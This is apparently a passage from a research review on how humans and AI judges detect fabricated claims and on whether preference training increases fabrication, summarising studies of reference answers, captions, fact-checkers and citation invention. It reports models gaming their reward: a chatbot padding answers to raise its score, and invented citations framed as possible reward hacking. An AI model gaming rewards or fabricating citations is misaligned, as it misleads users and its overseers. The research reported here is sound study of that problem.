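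The reference has to be correct, and often it isn't. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of them were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. To test the effect of a wrong reference, the researchers edited the experts' answers to reach the wrong conclusion in the same style. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across all five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with the expert's, 0.50 with one picked at random from another question, and 0.21 with the edited one. A plausible wrong reference thus misled the judges much more than an irrelevant one did. A few times a judge recognised that the reference was wrong and overruled it, but usually it marked correct answers down.

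Once people had verified them, GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as the experts' (0.61), so the benefit comes mainly from the reference being correct rather than from a person having written it. These judges all date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models can answer more of the questions themselves, so they should need a reference less often. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports a small test from November 2026 in which a GPT-5.4 judge saw the retrieved text. On average, its scores for whether the text supported an answer were almost the same as people's, but it scored correctness more generously.

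### Reward models that see captions or images

Reward models normally can't search, so developers have to put the source into the input. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They were training LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about images, and it often described objects that weren't there.

Crowd workers made 10,000 choices between pairs of answers. Their instructions were to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the two were equal, which left them much less discretion than most rating instructions do. They could also see the image. The reward model trained on their choices received the image too, but it was built from the same kind of model as the chatbot and was poor at recognizing what the image contained. It sometimes missed fabricated details, and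 the chatbot learned to raise its score by writing longer answers.

To solve this, the researchers also gave the reward model a written description of the image. For many images, the description was five captions people had written for an existing dataset, and for others it was a set of human-written explanations. The reward model received this text during its own training and whenever it scored an answer. If the chatbot mentioned a dog and none of the captions did, the reward model could compare the two texts, which is much easier for it than inspecting the picture.

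On a hallucination test with 96 questions about images, the chatbot scored 1.8 before reinforcement learning, 1.8 after ordinary RLHF and 2.1 after the version with captions. On a test of general helpfulness, ordinary RLHF raised the score from 86.3 to 93.4, and the version with captions raised it to 94.1. So ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing but no more accurate on the hallucination test, even though the workers had put accuracy first. The captions may not account for all of the improvement in accuracy, because the researchers also added penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

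Captions leave out most of what is in a picture. A reward model that treats them as complete will penalise true details they omit, and one that treats them as partial will accept some fabricated ones. The hallucination test had the same problem, because the version of GPT-4 that marked it couldn't see images and relied on a list of object categories and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether answers from two models contained hallucinations. But *RLHF-V* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could not detect hallucinations reliably on this test because the written annotations were incomplete.

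One example meant to show how training made the chatbot more helpful also illustrates the problem. The chatbot was asked where a photograph was taken. The reference answer was an airport in Houston, based on a sign welcoming visitors to the city. The trained chatbot named the George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said the sign gave the airport's name. The name may be right, but Houston has more than one airport, and nothing in the reference answer supports the choice.

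Later work suggests that a reward model may hardly use an image even when it has one. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three collections of preference data about images, then tested them without the images. On new examples from the same collection, accuracy fell by an average of only 2.8 points. The models had mostly learned to predict from the wording alone which answers tended to win.

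One of the three collections, POVID, was made by inserting hallucinations into good answers. The reward model trained on it picked the better answer 100% of the time with the image and 98.8% of the time without. The model could apparently recognise the inserted text by its style, for instance by its descriptions of things the question hadn't asked about. On examples from a different collection, its accuracy fell as low as 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. A rater can therefore score well on a test that relies on planted fabrications without checking any claims.

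Across all three collections, accuracy averaged 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The researchers then trained a second model on the text alone and gave more weight to the examples it got wrong, because a reward model would need the image for those. This raised the average on unfamiliar data to 78.5%. They think models learn text patterns first because these are easier to learn than anything in an image. That would also explain why captions were a sensible choice in 2023, though nobody seems to have repeated the test without captions.

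### People who can see the image

Access to the source might change how heavily people penalize an error, as well as how often they detect it. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 university students in China rate image descriptions from 0 to 100. Every description contained one planted error about a person's gender, age, clothing type or clothing colour. The students weren't told about the errors. For half the ratings they saw the image, and for the other half they saw a correct description of it instead.

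The condition without the image therefore isn't a condition without a source. The correct description differed from the wrong one by a single Chinese character, so it was closer to having the claim already matched to its passage. These are the average scores implied by the researchers' statistical model, where a lower score means a more serious error:

| Planted error | People, image | People, correct description | GPT-4o, image | GPT-4o, correct description |
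|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 26 | 37 | 70 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 38 | 48 | 79 |
| Age | 53 | 51 | 46 | 78 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 59 | 87 |

When raters could see the image, they scored descriptions with the wrong colour or type of clothing about 6 points lower, but their scores for descriptions with the wrong age or gender did not change significantly. Raters can notice a clothing error without the image if one sentence says "red" and the other says "blue", but the error seems to matter more when they can see the blue shirt. This effect is small compared with the differences between types of error. With the image present, raters scored descriptions with the wrong gender almost 30 points lower than those with the wrong age.

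This is one of the few results that concern how heavily raters penalize errors more than whether they detect them. However, the researchers didn't ask whether the students had noticed each error, so some of the difference could still come from errors they missed. If the result holds more widely, a rater with perfect access to the source would still penalize some fabricated details only lightly, because they don't seem important.

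GPT-4o was far more sensitive to the form of the source. It scored descriptions about 30 points lower when it had the image than when it had the correct text, whatever the error. Perhaps it gave credit for similarity when two sentences differed by only one character. Or it may give lower scores to descriptions of images in general. The experiment included no correct descriptions, so we can't tell whether the image made GPT-4o better at separating accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones.

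### Whether people use a source on the screen

People mostly ignore a source they have to click to open, as the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment did. Putting the document on the screen removes the extra click, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested this with 34 employees of a large company. Each answered eight questions from colleagues about matters such as travel rules and parental leave. The screen showed the conversation, a company document averaging about 550 words, and an answer suggested by a language model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The instructions warned that the AI might be wrong and told them to verify its answer against the document. Four of the suggestions were accurate, and four were hallucinations that the researchers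 had picked because they sounded relevant but had no support in the document.

The employees used at least part of the suggestion in 92% of the tasks where it was accurate and 13% of those where it was hallucinated. This is much better than most of the evidence on human raters would suggest, and it means that people with a short document, a clear instruction and a reason to read can reject most invented answers. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did much worse even with the article on their screens, perhaps because the employees had to write an answer, which is hard to do without finding the relevant passage, while someone can choose between two finished answers without opening the document.

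The 13% amounts to about 18 answers, all written by 12 of the 34 people. Preference data from a group like this would depend heavily on who did the rating.

People's finished answers were worse when the suggestion was hallucinated, even though they rejected most of the hallucinations. These answers averaged 4.34, compared with 5.77 when the suggestion was accurate, on a scale built from six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. Ashktorab and colleagues attribute the difference to the hallucinations. But the two sets of tasks used different questions, and the ones that made the model hallucinate were probably harder for people too. For one of them, the ideal answer was that the document didn't contain the information.

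The researchers also tried three ways to make people think harder. One group had to read the document before seeing the rest of the task, and another had to write their own answer before seeing the suggestion. For a third group, the software highlighted the sentences in the document most similar to the suggestion. None of the three significantly reduced the effect of the hallucinations, though with about 11 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. One participant complained that the highlighting almost never marked the part of the document that contained the answer. Similar wording is a poor guide when the suggestion is made up, because no passage supports it.

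Even people who had read the document sometimes accepted the AI's unsupported or false claims. One person first wrote, correctly or at least cautiously, that they didn't have the information. After seeing the AI's answer, they replaced this with the AI's unsupported claim that the customer had to sign up for a new employer's benefits. In another task, the AI wrongly said that employees could use the company credit card to book a hotel for personal travel. One participant found the passage that said to use a personal card and added it to the end of the AI's answer, but didn't delete the false part.

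## Who finds more unsupported claims when both can check

Some studies give people and AI judges a claim and some evidence, and ask whether the evidence supports the claim instead of asking which answer is better. These studies measure how often raters detect unsupported claims, not how heavily they penalise them.

Since 2024, AI judges have mostly matched or beaten human raters in these comparisons, but probably by less than the best-known figures suggest. One reason is that a rater can find more unsupported claims just by being stricter. A rater is better at detection only if it catches more unsupported claims without rejecting more supported ones. Checking this requires someone other than the raters to decide which claims really lack support, and most of the studies are weak on this point.

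### An early claim of superhuman fact-checking

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts and check each one through Google searches. Findeis and colleagues later gave their AI judge a similar tool.

According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI system, SAFE, gave the same verdict as human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If the sample was typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all the facts (0.28 × 0.76), while the reverse was true of at most 7%.

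Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises inflated claims about the technology, replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". Nobody had compared SAFE with professional fact-checkers.

The annotators and SAFE may not have had the same evidence either. *VERISCORE* (2024) points out that the only test of SAFE's accuracy used biographies from an earlier dataset, FActScore, which checks every claim against one Wikipedia article. SAFE could search the whole web. If an annotator rejected a claim because the article didn't mention it, and SAFE found it on another site, SAFE would be counted as correct even though the annotator was right that the article didn't support the claim. *VERISCORE* also reports that SAFE does worse on subjects that aren't centred on particular people, places or things.

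SAFE makes mistakes that a careful reader wouldn't, because it checks claims against only the short snippets on Google's results page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives the example of a claim that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. SAFE marked this true claim as unsupported because none of the snippets clearly supported it, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page did.

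### When AI judges disagree with the human labels

News summaries are a simpler test because the article is the only source. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used two existing datasets in which three experts had already checked each machine-written summary. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same articles and summaries. Each model had to quote the first text in the summary that the article didn't support, if any, and give its reasons.

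Two people then reviewed cases in which the two models and the existing label didn't all agree. They covered all 41 such cases from the smaller dataset, QAGS-C, and the first 100 of 242 from the larger one, SummEval. When both models disagreed with the label, these adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% of the time on SummEval. The percentages rest on only 21 and 63 cases, which break down like this:

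| Verdicts in conflict | Adjudicators sided with the models, QAGS-C | Adjudicators sided with the models, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models found a hallucination, the label didn't | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| The label found a hallucination, neither model did | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |

If the adjudicators were right, the models caught 43 hallucinations that the experts had missed and raised one false alarm. They also correctly cleared 27 summaries that the experts had rejected, but missed 13 hallucinations.

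But the adjudicators were two of the study's authors, and they could see the models' reasons and the exact words the models flagged, while the existing label came with no explanation. People's judgments tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen (anchoring), and a specific written objection is probably more persuasive than a bare label. When the adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a case, five votes decided it: one from each adjudicator, one from each model and the original label.

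Anchoring could have had a large effect across the full set of 141 conflicts. In 101 of them, at least one model had pointed to a supposed hallucination, and the adjudicators found hallucinations in 94 of these. In the other 40, only the old label indicated a hallucination, and the adjudicators found hallucinations in 13. The models may have been right, but the numbers would be much the same if the adjudicators had gone along with almost any written objection. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' explanations can influence adjudicators.

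An earlier study, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem. Its adjudicators were again two of the authors, but they saw neither the original label nor the models' verdict. The researchers combined the verdicts of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two small open models on 640 examples, which included summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. This combined verdict differed from the original label in about 28% of the examples. The adjudicators sided with the models in about 46% of those disagreements, from 28% for paraphrases to 62% for dialogue.

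If we assume the models and the label were right whenever they agreed, the original labels were correct about 87% of the time and the models about 85%. The models did better when confident. When they gave more than 95% probability to a verdict that contradicted the label, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

The gap between 46% and Atasoy and colleagues' 71% to 87% doesn't measure anchoring, because the later study used much newer models and its figures cover only cases where both of them agreed. A small follow-up study could measure the effect of anchoring by having new adjudicators review the same 141 summaries without seeing any of the verdicts.

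Nahum and colleagues also provide some support for Marcus's objection. They had three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, label each of 400 examples. The workers' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07, while GPT-4's answers to four versions of the prompt had a kappa of 0.71. A model can repeat the same mistake four times, so consistency doesn't prove accuracy. But workers who agree this little can't be reliable detectors, and an AI judge doesn't need to be very good to beat them. The researchers chose workers with minimal qualifications, so trained annotators would presumably do better.

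### People who overlook the supporting passage

It would be natural to expect people who check carelessly to accept too many claims. In a large comparison from 2025, they rejected too many. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave people and GPT-4o the same sentences from AI-written answers, along with the first passage each sentence cited. Most passages were only 500 to 1,000 characters long. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had trained the human judges. These were the verdicts on 6,742 sentences:

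| Verdict | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The passage fully supports the sentence | 2,752 | 3,110 |
| It supports part of the sentence | 1,652 | 2,421 |
| It doesn't support the sentence | 2,338 | 1,211 |

People judged claims unsupported almost twice as often as GPT-4o did, and the two agreed only 56% of the time. Based only on how many claims each flagged, people were much better at finding unsupported ones.

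Another person then judged a random sample of the disagreements from scratch. This person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31%. In half of the sampled cases, including some from a second part of the study, this person found full support. Many of the original rejections therefore seem to have been mistaken. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One judge found no support for a sentence saying Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the passage gave both ages.

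GPT-4o made other mistakes. It sometimes ignored the end of a sentence and rated the whole sentence as fully supported, so an invented detail added to a true statement could get through. It also rated some sentences as partially supported when they only shared a theme with the passage. The independent judge often disagreed with both sides, so GPT-4o's advantage was modest, and it depends on one person's judgment.

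The study also gives some evidence on anchoring. For 14 other topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, so the label may not explain the whole increase. When the human judges overruled GPT-4o, the independent judge matched GPT-4o 52% of the time and the human judges 37%. Seeing the label may have made the human judges agree too readily in some cases, but they also seem to have been wrong in many of the cases where they disagreed.

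### A grader with web access

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares people with an AI grader that can search the web and looks for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. People independently judged the claims that the grader had extracted from the answers, and agreed with it about 75% of the time. After manually inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans".

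OpenAI doesn't identify the inspectors or report how often they sided with the grader. If they were employees who could read the grader's evidence before deciding, the result has the same weakness as Atasoy and colleagues' adjudication. The card also doesn't describe the people who made the original judgments, so we can't tell whether the grader did better than experts or only better than contractors working in a hurry.

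The grader also had an advantage because it chose which claims were judged. If it failed to extract an invented detail, the human raters never judged that detail, and the omission couldn't count as a miss. The comparison therefore measures how well the grader judges the claims it extracts, but not how many fabrications it finds in a whole answer.

Agreement of 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many claims each side marked as wrong. If the grader and the human raters each marked 15% of the claims as wrong at random, they would still agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), because both would accept most claims. The real agreement was presumably better than random, but the percentage alone can't show this.

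Even so, OpenAI's conclusion is plausible. Checking a claim on the open web is slow, and people miss a lot even when they know the subject and have good reason to be careful.

### Specialists checking reports in their own field

In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training checked long research reports written by AI. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims to check, the researchers hid some with known answers. Some of these were true statements with a verified citation. Others were sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to add an error, such as an invented reference, a misattributed citation or an overly broad conclusion. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that they had to pass them to receive full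 pay.

The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four out of five of these claims were unsupported, so a rater who rejected all of them would have been right about 80% of the time. The specialists' score means they caught between about 51% of the unsupported claims, if they accepted every supported one, and 76%, if they rejected every supported one. Even with access to the literature, they therefore missed at least 24% of the planted errors, and probably more.

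The specialists then acted as auditors while AI checkers reviewed the same kind of claims. When a checker disagreed with the current verdict, a specialist decided whether the checker's evidence or the existing reasoning was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%.

This complicates the objection about anchoring. Seeing an AI judge's argument can lead people to the right answer, and here the researchers knew the right answers in advance. However, most of the hidden claims contained errors, so accepting every objection would also have raised the score. The specialists also had more chances to think about the claims, and the study describes no group that rechecked them without AI help. Huang and colleagues make a good case for using AI checkers to assist experts. Their results don't show that people can spot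 a persuasive but mistaken objection to a true claim, as Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators needed to do.

### Better detection or a stricter standard

The number of unsupported claims an AI judge finds can depend a lot on how strict it is. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three AI judges read each video's transcript, title and description and decided whether they supported the claim. A judge that found a claim unsupported had to choose a reason. "Unverifiable" meant that the claim contained specific details absent from all the evidence, which is close to a fabricated detail. "Overstated" meant that the claim exaggerated what the video conveyed.

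The table shows the approximate share of general-knowledge claims that each judge flagged:

| Judge | All unsupported claims | Unverifiable | Overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-5.2 flagged about three times as many claims as the other two, but most of the extra flags were for overstatement. It flagged only slightly more claims for unverifiable details. The judges could give only one reason per claim, so they may have classified some of the same faults differently. Even so, the totals alone could make GPT-5.2 seem three times as good at catching fabricated details.

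The researchers also compared the judges with two human annotators. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, out of 102. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to the model's stricter view of overstatement, a likely explanation given the table. But no third person decided who was right, so some of the 12 could be real problems the annotator missed. GPT-5.2 also accepted six claims that this annotator had rejected, so it wasn't just applying the same standard more strictly.

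The second annotator labelled a different set of 101 claims and rejected 46 of them. GPT-5.2 flagged 45 of those, along with five that the annotator had accepted. Grok was more lenient than either person, accepting 14 claims that the first annotator had rejected and seven that the second had rejected. AI judges are therefore not always stricter than people, and the choice of model can matter as much as the choice between a model and a person. People also differ in strictness, and the two annotators agreed on about 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

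Some of the judges' flags were probably mistakes caused by incomplete evidence. For example, a figure that appeared on screen but not in the transcript may look invented. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for about 1,000 claims, half of which had counted as unsupported on the text alone. With the videos, about 125 more claims had support, roughly a quarter of those flagged earlier.

Web searches can cause a similar problem by returning pages that are related to a claim but don't settle it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that language models' most common error on informal and scientific claims was answering "not enough information" too often. A system that treats this verdict as a sign of fabrication will flag true details whose source it failed to find. The same study traces most apparent failures to problems in the human labels, and warns that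 these problems alone may explain accuracy differences of less than five points.

In the clearest example of strictness, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared GPT-5 Mini's judgments with human labels from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Using reference answers, GPT-5 Mini accepted only four of the 873 answers that people had labelled incorrect, but it also rejected 83 of the 980 (8.5%) that people had labelled correct. The rejected answers typically had the facts right but were hedged or incomplete, so in most cases the judge was applying a stricter standard of correctness rather than finding errors that people had missed.

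The true rate of such rejections may be higher. Before calculating the figures, Fujikawa and Sato had the model reassess from memory each answer it had rejected, and they discarded 147 that it now rated correct. If people had labelled all of those correct, the model would initially have rejected about 20% of the correct answers. Used as a training reward, such a judge would catch nearly all the falsehoods in this test, but it would also penalize some correct answers that contain a hedge as heavily as false ones.

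## What training on human or AI preferences does to fabrication

If raters reward fabricated details, training a model on their choices could make it fabricate more. The argument goes like this:

1. Raters choose an answer more often when it contains invented details.
2. A reward model learns this preference from their choices, or a chatbot learns it directly through DPO.
3. Training then makes answers with invented details more common.

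If all of this is true, preference training increases fabrication, and the model that fabricates more will be the one trained on preferences from whichever kind of rater rewards invented details more.

Not every rater favours invented details. Casual voters on Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations, but the researchers who voted on SciArena marked answers down for bad ones. Reward models learn to favour length and confidence more easily than accuracy, so they would probably learn to reward detail before they learned to penalise invented detail.

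### How a small preference could grow

RLHF tries to raise the average reward while a penalty, weighted by β, keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. This objective has an exact solution, which DPO also aims for, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. In that solution, training multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives answer A instead of answer B by

exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

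For the imaginary rater in the worked example who catches only one invention in ten, an answer with three invented details scores 0.3 higher than a plainer one and wins 57% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, training multiplies the odds of giving the fabricating answer by e³, or about 20. If the starting model fabricated in 10% of its answers, and the answers were otherwise equally good, the trained model would fabricate in 69%.

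When a rater catches three in ten fabricated details, the fabricating answer wins 43% of comparisons. By the same formula, training lowers the fabrication rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

In theory, which way raters lean matters much more than how strongly. The actual changes should be much smaller, because real training stops well short of the exact solution and two answers are rarely equal in every other respect. But the calculation shows why a 57% win rate isn't reassuring.

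It also assumes that the raters' preferences are the only thing changing the model. A finished chatbot has also been through supervised fine-tuning and often other kinds of reinforcement learning, and any of these could make it fabricate more. The most useful studies therefore test the same model after each training stage.

### Fabricated citations after each stage of training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) did this for invented references. The study began with twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. They came from three families (Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion), each at four stages: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the final stage.

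Each checkpoint answered 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third concerned works that didn't exist and so had no correct citation. Naboulsi asked every question with four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. Software looked up each citation in five databases, and an AI judge with web search reviewed the ones it couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricating if it contained at least one invented citation. An answer with no citations counted as honest.

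Compared with the base models, the odds of fabricating were 10.0 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 17.1 times after DPO and 17.0 times after the final stage. On the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, about four-fifths of the rise came before any training on preference data. The margins of error are wide (5.5 to 18.4 for supervised fine-tuning, 9.3 to 31.4 for DPO), so the exact split is uncertain, but preferences alone probably don't explain the rise.

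Base models rarely cite anything, and an answer without citations can't contain a fake one. Only 5% to 21% of their answers had a citation, against 55% to 67% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% to 84% after DPO. Much of the early jump in fabrication therefore comes from models learning to give references at all. DPO then raised the number of citations per answer by a further 53% to 75%, depending on the model family. An answer with three fake references counts the same as an answer with one, so the odds may understate how many extra fakes DPO produced.

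The study also provides little evidence about human preferences. Naboulsi labels the final stage RLHF, but for both Tülu families it was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks whether an answer is correct, without a rater. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in the Tülu preference data.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi published the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model. The main prediction was that fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about obscure but real works. A model can rarely recall such works, just as it can't recall works that don't exist, but an honest answer would differ between the two. Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricated only because they couldn't remember, they should treat both kinds of question alike.

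Fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known works as on obscure ones, contrary to the prediction. On obscure works, the modelled chance of a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The ratio between the two slopes was 1.09 per stage, with a margin of error from 0.98 to 1.21. The study had planned for 23 checkpoints but used twelve, which gave it only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three more, which raised this chance to 83%. The result was null again, and the ratio fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

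The failed prediction counts against the idea that training teaches models to fabricate most when the subject is obscure. It does less damage to the broader amplification argument. A rater who gives credit for citations without checking them has no reason to give more credit when the subject is obscure. If raters like that shaped the training, fabrication should rise on every kind of question, which is roughly what happened.

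### Asking for citations

The strongest result comes from changing the prompt and leaving the model alone. One prompt asked the question with no further instructions, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. These are the modelled shares of answers with a fabricated citation, where "post-trained" covers every stage after the base model:

| Models | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations |
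|---|---|---|
| Base (original twelve checkpoints) | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained (original twelve) | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base (all fifteen) | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Post-trained (all fifteen) | 35.2% | 74.9% |

Asking for citations roughly doubled fabrication in post-trained models. A third prompt, which asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, raised their rate only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the increase.

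The original three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, mostly because they stopped citing. But the fabrication rate of the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, one of the three later additions, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Perhaps its developers had already included chatbot-style answers in its training text.

The size of the increase depends on the measurement. When Naboulsi hand-checked 20 of the citations that the databases had confirmed as real, only 12 were. The AI judge therefore re-examined 6,852 citations of this kind, and the table shows the corrected figures. Without the correction, the post-trained rate rises from 31.7% to 57.2%. The judge isn't very accurate either. In a blind check of 150 citations, it caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated were. Naboulsi did the hand-labelling alone. The judge also became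 more likely to call citations fabricated partway through the study, although a test found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others.

Counting an answer as fabricated if any citation is fake also exaggerates the effect of asking for more citations. If each citation has a 50% chance of being invented, an answer with one citation contains a fake one half the time and an answer with two does 75% of the time, even though the rate per citation is the same. When Naboulsi controlled for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio comparing base and post-trained models fell from 6.8 to 2.3. Some of the effect remained, but much of it came from post-trained models citing more.

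### Obedience as a rival explanation

Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on a measure while defeating its purpose, but that the study doesn't prove it. The main rival explanation is that post-trained models do what people ask. A model asked for two citations writes two even when it can't look anything up, and this could happen even if nobody had rewarded invented references.

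The result for the fourth prompt fits this explanation. That prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and 32% of answers then contained a citation, compared with 68% for the neutral prompt. At least some of the models evidently left citations out more often when the instructions favoured it.

The two explanations overlap, though. Raters who prefer the answer that supplies two sources, without checking them, reward both obedience and fabrication. Raters who checked would teach the model that declining is sometimes better. An experiment that changed the reward during training could separate the two explanations, but Naboulsi's study didn't do this.

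Training could teach a model not to invent references only if the model's internal activity differed between real and invented ones. Naboulsi looked for such a difference in the smaller Tülu 3 model by training simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity. A probe scores 0.5 if it is guessing and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones scored 0.95 on statements but only 0.43 on citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A second probe, trained on citations, scored 0.89 on citations from new questions. Question difficulty didn't explain this result.

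So the model's activity contains information that distinguishes many of its fake references from its real ones. This makes it less likely that fabrication is unavoidable for a model without a search engine. As Naboulsi points out, it doesn't mean that the model knows the references are fake. The test also used a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model instead of the planned 70-billion one.

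### What a careless rater would choose

Naboulsi's last experiment tested whether a rater who looked only at the surface of citations would prefer the models that fabricate more. A small statistical model stood in for the rater. Its four inputs were the number of citations in an answer, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the journals looked. It had no information about whether the works existed. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers, then tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers, each with one from the OLMo 2 base model and one from the finished version.

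It chose the finished model's answer 86% of the time. When the two answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, with 856 of the 904 pairs tied. The preference was therefore almost entirely for more citations, and there is little sign that realistic-looking authors and journals added to it.

This shows what a careless rater would reward. Search Arena users also favoured answers with more citations, but the researchers on SciArena hardly did. Naboulsi's mechanism is therefore plausible for preference data from casual users, but much less so for data from specialists.

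### Confident wrong answers

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied fabrication in short factual answers, such as the name of a film's director, rather than in references. They asked 22,267 trivia questions and counted a wrong answer as confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. They tested the same four 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoints as Naboulsi, so the two sets of results can be set side by side. The last column is calculated from Huang and colleagues' figures.

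| Stage | Citations per answer (Naboulsi) | Confident right answers (Huang and colleagues) | Confident wrong answers (Huang and colleagues) | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.26 | 6.5% | 0.3% (63) | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.89 | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 1.37 | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 1.41 | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

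Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest proportional increase in confident errors, multiplying them by four. But it added only 195 errors, while DPO added 363 and the final stage added 231, so most of the increase came after supervised fine-tuning.

Software supplied the rewards in the last stage, so raters' preference for invented details could not have caused the increase there. This kind of training seems to make models more certain, whether they are right or wrong.

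Huang and colleagues offer an explanation of how DPO could make a model overconfident. Its formula always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, even after the model has learned to prefer the right one, so training keeps pushing the model toward more certainty. They tested this by running DPO repeatedly on the same preference data with a Mistral model. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, then fell to 2,137 after ten. This is about the closest thing to direct evidence that more preference training increases confident errors, though eight passes is more than normal practice. The explanation doesn't require raters to like fabrication, since in principle even a perfect fact-checker's choices could make a model too sure of itself on questions the training data doesn't cover.

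A confident wrong answer isn't quite the same as a fabricated detail. The base model may give a wrong name just as often but assign it a lower probability, which a reader can't see from the text. The study doesn't show whether training also made the models wrong more often, because its tables conflict. The finished versions of Mistral and Llama are less accurate than their base models in one table and more accurate in another.

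### Truthfulness went down in one study and up in another

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, also tested models after each stage, but with human preference data. The data came from Anthropic's HH dataset and included about 100,000 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. They put four small models (three Pythia models and Llama 7B) through supervised fine-tuning, then trained separate copies with DPO and with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They measured truthfulness with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

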